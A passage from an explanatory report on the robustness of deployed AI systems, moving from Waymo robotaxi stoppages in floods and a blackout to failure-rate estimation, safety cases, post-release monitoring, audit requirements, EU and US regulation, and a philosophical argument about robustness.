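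The pattern was similar, although nothing suggests that the remote staff were overloaded. One traffic jam drained many batteries at once, and recovery crews had to get through the same jam to reach the cars. Smith's point applied again. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at one junction with a line of other Waymos waiting behind it instead of driving round. Human drivers took some time to realise that they had to overtake the whole line. Waymo correctly attributed the disruption to extreme congestion, but the date and place of the fireworks were known long in advance.

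A software update did not fully solve Waymo's problem with flooded roads. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a software update but then had to pause service in Atlanta when another car drove into a flooded street. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo had suspended service in six cities by late May. It also describes a mass stoppage at another company, when at least a hundred robotaxis run by China's Baidu stopped in traffic at once that spring.

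San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain on 18 November 2026, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. Waymo still had cars on the road, and CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two that blocked traffic in flooded streets. The company paused the service at around 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before staff could move her car remotely into the right-hand lane.

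Five cars is far fewer than the dozens stuck in July or the roughly 60 that people had to collect after the blackout. The counts come from different people using different definitions, and the events differed in severity. Still, a smaller fleet and a pause in the morning probably limited the damage.

Five days later, Waymo paused its service before bad weather arrived. It did so at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city, because storms and unusually high tides were forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). During the blackout, the company had withdrawn its cars only after they blocked the streets.

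That makes the streets safer but the service less dependable, like the car in the first section that slows when snow hides the road. It causes little harm while residents have other ways to travel. If many came to rely on robotaxis, they would lose their transport in a storm, just when some needed to leave.

### What could have been foreseen

In its filing, Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. The city replied that everyone knows widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, however a company describes them. Smith called the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. He pointed out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for emergencies. He added that he and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans that account for remote staff and recovery crews being overwhelmed.

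The separate elements were familiar. Waymo had a rule for dark signals and a procedure for requests. There had also been a warning about the emergency line on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called it five times, spent 38 minutes on the phone and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Nobody seems to have tested how the elements would work together with hundreds of cars in the same blackout. The result was close to an interaction failure, since the cars stopped and waited as their designers intended, and the staff answered as fast as they could.

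A planner could have found this weakness without predicting a substation fire. In the queue example, a backlog forms whenever moving cars send requests more often than once every 30 minutes, whether the cause is a blackout, a flood, a street festival or a faulty software update. A company can find its own threshold by replaying recorded requests to its staff at two, three and five times the normal rate. An alert based on queue length would respond to any of these causes. Waymo's new alert, as its filing describes it, responds to a rise in requests about dark signals, so it might not detect a surge with a different cause.

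The city asked the regulator to also require exercises in which companies and emergency services talk through an imagined disaster and, where requested, practise on the road. Such an exercise could have revealed that a dispatcher calling about a blocked ambulance might wait on hold behind other callers. It is less likely to reveal a problem that no participant has thought of. An exercise based on the December blackout would have tested the remote staff and the emergency line, but probably not whether batteries last through a traffic jam in July.

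Expanding a service in stages can reveal hazards that nobody foresaw. In new cities, Waymo carries its own employees first, then people on a waiting list, and then everyone. In Houston and Dallas, it took about six months in each city to go from the second stage to the third. Staged expansion is a good way to find local hazards that come up every week, such as confusing junctions or bad drainage.

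Staged expansion is a poor way to find rare operating conditions. Suppose a city has a large blackout once every ten years on average. A six-month stage then has about a 5% chance of including one, and even if it does, the fleet may be too small to overload anyone. Across a company's whole network, though, such events are not rare. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put Waymo's expansion at 15 US cities and counting. If each of 15 cities has the same assumed blackout rate, and the blackouts are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is 78%. A company that expands in stages should therefore expect its first large emergency to come when it is already big.

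The remaining protection is to limit the conditions in which the cars operate. These limits, called the operational design domain, usually describe what one vehicle may encounter, such as rain, darkness or a type of road. Waymo's cars could handle dark traffic signals, and each could cross most of them. The trouble came from the number of cars that needed an answer at the same time, which is a condition of the whole fleet and is not on a list of weather and road types.

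Some companies set limits of this kind. Amazon-owned Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. Such a limit works even if nobody knows what caused the surge, but it has to take effect quickly. In the queue example, about 80 cars are standing ten minutes after the blackout starts and about 125 after twenty, so any order to withdraw then reaches a fleet that is already partly stuck.

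Storms have become the easiest case because forecasts give companies more time to prepare. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, the emergency that worries Koopman most, and an earthquake might also bring down the phone network. Staff could then no longer reach the cars, so the number of available staff in the queue formula would be zero and every car would eventually stop. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The company could easily test this with one car, but rehearsing it with several hundred would be much harder, because they would all need a parking space at once on streets that fire engines are trying to use.

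## What evidence would show that a deployed system is robust

A company that wants to enlarge a robotaxi fleet or sell a diagnostic tool to hospitals has to convince others that its system is robust. It usually has test scores for the model and some experience of the system in use. To use these as evidence about the whole system, it has to estimate how often the model will fail in the conditions it will meet and what those failures would cause.

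### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method for the first task. It estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next input it receives, in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each so small that all its inputs have the same correct label. To choose the size, find the two closest examples with different labels and make the cells narrower than the gap between them.
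2. Use a sample of real inputs to estimate how often each cell will occur in use. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile.
3. Give the model random inputs from each cell and count the share it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate f by its frequency w and add the results:

λ = Σ w(i) × f(i).

Suppose a delivery robot's obstacle classifier operates in only three kinds of conditions, each treated as one cell. After a year, the company adds routes on which the robot faces the setting sun.

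| Condition | Failure rate | Share of inputs at first | Contribution | Share with the new routes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.00009 | 0.80 | 0.00008 |
| Rain | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low sun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.6% | 1 | 5.1% |

At first, low sun accounts for one input in a hundred and about five failures in six. On the new routes, the unchanged model fails more than eight times as often. The company can calculate this without testing the model again, because the failure rate in each condition is the same and only the share of inputs from each condition has changed.

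Dong and colleagues used far smaller cells in one of their tests, where each input is a point in a square and the classifier learns which of two labels it has. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, which made 62,500 of them. The failure rate weighted by how common points were in each cell was 0.49%, higher than the simple average over the cells of 0.30%, because points were most common near the boundary between the labels, where the model made most of its mistakes.

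The same model mislabelled 1.8% of held-out points. That gap is a concern because, if the held-out points resemble future ones, their error rate is a fair estimate of the same probability. The gap was wider on a dataset with few points (8.0% against 0.83%) and narrower on one with many (0.79% against 0.52%), as we would expect if it came from cells that contain no known example.

The inputs in those cells have no labels, so the researchers run the model on random inputs from each cell and treat its most common answer as correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer across about 95% of a cell, the method treats that answer as correct and records a failure rate of about 5%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label some of those regions.

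The problem is worse for images, since dividing even eight measurements into 250 parts each would produce more than 10¹⁹ cells. The researchers therefore compressed each image into a short list of numbers, estimated frequencies from those lists, and tested the neighbourhoods of a random sample of images they already had. Their estimate covers situations close to the collected images and provides little information about others.

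The method is still useful for comparing models, because it combines accuracy and resistance to small changes in one number. Dong and colleagues trained two versions of a sign detector for a small ground robot, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had an average precision of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary one, and the weighted estimate suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in resistance.

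The figure is also an average per input, and the method treats successive inputs as independent. A car runs a stop sign only after a series of misses, and a blackout affects hundreds of cars at once, so an assessor cannot work out the system's failure rate from the model's alone.

### From a failure rate to a safety argument

In British nuclear regulation, operators must present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Dong and colleagues adapt the idea to systems that contain machine learning. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Because that is vague, the assessor replaces it with the claim that the system meets a list of requirements, and argues separately that meeting them would make it safe enough. The assessor then splits each requirement into smaller claims until there is direct evidence for each, such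 as a test result.

A fault tree is a diagram of how faults in a system's parts combine to cause a harmful event, such as an inspection vehicle coming too close to an underwater pipeline. Analysts use it to calculate the probability of that event. If the event needs two faults together, they multiply the probabilities of the faults, and the assumption that the faults are independent matters most in this step.

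Suppose the delivery robot has a second camera with its own network, and hits an obstacle only if both networks miss it. The second network misses 0.6% of obstacles in clear daylight and rain but 40% in low sun, or about 1% overall. Multiplying the two networks' average miss rates, 0.6% and 1%, predicts 6 double misses per 100,000 obstacles. But 1% of obstacles are met in low sun, where the first network misses 50% and the second 40%. Double misses in low sun alone therefore make up 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 of all cases, or 200 per 100,000, which is more than 30 times the prediction. A fault tree therefore works better with a separate failure rate for each condition than with a single average. An assessor who multiplies the rates within each condition and then adds the results gets the right answer, as long as the two networks' misses are independent within each condition.

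Someone also has to decide how rare the harmful event must be. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing AI systems with people who do the same job, but for underwater inspection they found that accident statistics for divers and remote operators were lacking.

The weakest part of a safety argument is usually the list of things that could go wrong. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, work through an example from a German project on driverless regional trains. Its track detector marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. They divide the concern that the detector lacks robustness into three goals:

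- explain why deliberate attacks on the images do not matter here, which the project did by judging them extremely unlikely;
- show that the detector scores above a set threshold in every listed condition, including sensor noise, bad light, bad weather, dust on the lens and partly hidden track;
- search for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

The researchers include the third goal because they concede that it is hard to show that the list is complete. They also warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence, since it may be unclear how the component's score affects the safety of the whole train. They leave the choice of thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

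A further gap in the second goal is that each condition is tested separately. The robot arms that could handle a tight fit and a new colour separately mostly failed when they faced both. A train will also face combined conditions, such as fog with dust on the lens. The six conditions the researchers list form only 15 pairs, so testing every pair would be practical.

An assessor can also check the fault tree itself through fault injection, though only for faults that someone anticipated.

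### Monitoring after release

A safety argument describes the system and its surroundings on the day someone wrote it. Operators can measure much of what has changed since then without knowing whether the model's answers were right. They can track the mix of inputs and outputs, the model's stated confidence, the number of requests for human help and how long people take to answer them.

Suppose the robot company counts how many inputs in each batch of 100 come from low sun, and sends an alert if there are five or more. At the original share of 1%, chance alone would trigger an alert in about 3 batches in 1,000. At the new share of 10%, about 98 batches in 100 would trigger one. But real low-sun inputs arrive in clusters, because the sun is low at the same times every day, so the company would have to compare whole days or weeks.

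A large change in the inputs can raise the failure rate less than a small one. If 30% of inputs moved from clear daylight to rain, the model's failure rate would rise only from 0.6% to 0.9%, but if 9% moved to low sun, it would rise to 5.1%. An alarm that measures how much the inputs have changed would rank the move to rain as more serious. Recalculating the weighted failure rate ranks the two correctly, which is a good reason to keep the test results for each cell.

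Some changes cannot be seen in the inputs. A bank may see the same kinds of loan applicant as last year, but more of them will default if interest rates have risen. The bank learns which ones only months later, when they stop paying. Other organisations can get answers sooner by having people check a random sample. If the robot company's staff check 100 random inputs a week, a model that fails 0.6% of the time will make three or more mistakes in about 2% of weeks, while one that fails 5.1% of the time will do so in about 89%.

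Many developers would like to rely on the model's confidence instead, but both the Princeton study of agents and *ODP-Bench* found that such signals can be poor guides to where a model fails. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, describe the simplest version, which treats an input as unfamiliar if the model's probability for its preferred answer falls below a threshold. They propose combining such checks and returning an error code to the rest of the software when one fails. This would turn some silent failures into visible ones, but it doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong.

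People are often the first to notice a failure. Abdelkader and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners, and 19 listed silent failure among their five main problems with models in use, more than listed any other problem. When asked how they found out that a model was not working properly, 19 mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts and online groups, but the answers fit Paul and Nandy's finding that silent failures took days to notice and crashes took minutes.

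Earlier evidence expires at different rates, depending on what has changed. The table applies this to the cell-weighting method.

| What changed | What an assessor can keep | What needs redoing |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Cells and their failure rates | Frequencies |
| The model, or how a server runs it | Cells and frequencies | Failure rates |
| The camera, or how software prepares its images | Possibly the list of hazards | Cells, frequencies and failure rates |
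| The correct answers, as with the loans | Frequencies | Labels and failure rates |
| A backup, or the number of staff on call | Everything about the model | The fault tree |

Dong and colleagues recommend updating the frequencies from live data and redrawing the cells if new examples show that differently labelled inputs are closer together than previously thought.

### What practitioners want from an audit

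An auditor judges whether all this evidence supports the claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues tried to list what a robustness audit should cover, and they know of no earlier attempt. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. The requirements concern the people involved (such as the auditor's independence), the data, the model, its outputs, the workflow around it and monitoring after release.

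An audit of a deployed system should state the system boundary, the disturbances it considered and the reasons for anything it left out. It should trace selected failures through the data, model, software, infrastructure and users. Auditors should repeat it at planned intervals and after events such as retraining, a change in deployment, a failure or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

The researchers then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the requirements. They received 143 replies, or 8.3%, and used 128. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported, meaning at least three quarters of the ratings were favourable, and the other two as supported.

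The high agreement is unsurprising. Few people would object to checking audit data for errors, and respondents rated each requirement separately, so nobody had to choose which to drop if time or money ran short. People who answer a long survey on robustness audits probably also view such audits more favorably than those who ignored it.

Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover models, data and services from outside suppliers, whose workings an auditor may be unable to inspect. The researchers added a 44th requirement, that an audit should identify these parts, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access weakens the audit's conclusion. None of the 128 respondents rated this requirement because the researchers added it after the survey. It may be one of the most important, given how little most hosting companies disclose about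 the models they run.

The study did not test whether audits that follow the list work better. Nobody has yet used the list in a real audit and checked whether the systems that passed later failed less often than those that did not.

### What the EU and the US ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require evidence of robustness for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, health care and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers that breach their duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

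The Article's robustness rule says that a high-risk system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, particularly those that arise from its interactions with people or other systems. Providers may meet this duty with backups or fail-safe plans, but the Article doesn't specify how much load a backup must handle, and load was the weak point of Waymo's fallback in the blackout.

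The Article also covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape its later training data. On a plain reading, this requirement doesn't cover a model that stays fixed while people adapt to it, such as a loan model whose applicants learn what raises their scores.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) objects that these duties contain no metrics, tests or thresholds, so a provider can't tell in advance how much robustness is enough. It argues that a single threshold would not work either, because a filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, while a shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept some false alerts.

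The Act leaves the details to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks, and that a further part with tests and metrics was in preparation. They propose general standards for shared terms, sector standards that list the relevant risks, and a public collection of methods that companies can add to. This would help, but their account of robustness concerns how changes in the input affect predictions. A sector standard based on it could require tests on blurred X-rays but omit tests for a queue that delivers the images late, although the Article covers both kinds of fault.

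The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed providers' high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Companies that wait for the standards before collecting evidence could still run short of time, because the Swedish trial took more than four years from first enrolment to final results.

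In the United States, the main federal guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in 2023. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", which is easier to test than ISO's "any circumstances". It adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that limit harm to people. Under the framework, organisations should document how far their results apply beyond the conditions of development, monitor the system and its components in use, and decide who is responsible for switching it off. Like Article 15, the framework sets no thresholds.

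### Whether trustworthy behaviour can be robust everywhere

Levin Hornischer, a philosopher at LMU Munich, has proved that one ideal of robustness is out of reach whatever the standards require. In Hornischer (2026), *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, a behaviour is something a model does with some inputs and not others, such as labelling an image a stop sign. A model shows a behaviour robustly at an input if it also shows it at every relevantly similar input. He starts from four premises that sound reasonable:

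- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly at an input, it shows the behaviour at that input.
- Robustness: wherever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: if a model does not show a trustworthy behaviour at some input, there is an input at which it robustly does not show it. For a stop-sign label, this could be an all-black image.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then it is also trustworthy that nobody can trick the model into that behaviour with a similar input.

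The conclusion is that a trustworthy behaviour can have no boundary. Among inputs linked by similarity, the model must show it always or never.

To see why, call an input borderline if the model does not show the behaviour there but does at some similar input. By Moore-closure, the absence of borderline inputs is a trustworthy behaviour. If there were a borderline input, Countermodels would then require a robustly borderline input, meaning one where all similar inputs are borderline too. None of those similar inputs would show the behaviour. But by Factivity the robustly borderline input is borderline, so at least one similar input would show the behaviour, which is a contradiction. There are therefore no borderline inputs. Robustness completes the proof by ruling out inputs that show the behaviour beside similar ones that don't.

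A practitioner would reject Countermodels. For example, a fever alarm might sound above 38 °C and rely on a thermometer that may be wrong by just under 0.1 degrees. The borderline readings lie between 37.9 and 38 °C, a band 0.1 degrees wide. A robustly borderline reading would need a band twice as wide, so there isn't one, and no nurse would consider that a fault in the alarm. Countermodels is plausible for "sounds the alarm", since 36 °C is a clear case of silence, but not for the more complicated behaviour that Moore-closure adds.

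Rejecting inputs that the alarm flags does not make a system robust if robustness is defined by a fixed distance. The alarm, like any useful classifier, gives different answers to nearly identical inputs on either side of its threshold. It therefore cannot be robust close to that threshold, and the word "wherever" has to be removed from the Robustness premise.

Hornischer considers two weaker definitions, and Countermodels fails under both. One lets the distance shrink as an input approaches the boundary. The fever alarm then counts as robust, but so does almost any neural network that gives a label when its score passes a threshold, including those that a tiny change to an image can fool. The other requires only that the behaviour be likely among nearby inputs, for example with a probability above 70%. Hornischer thinks this definition is more promising, though it needs more work. It is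 also the closest to what Dong and colleagues measure, since a cell's failure rate is the share of nearby inputs that the model gets wrong.

As with networks, declining to answer near a boundary helps here. If the thermometer displays "measure again" between 37.8 and 38.2 °C, an error of 0.1 degrees can no longer change "fever" to "normal".
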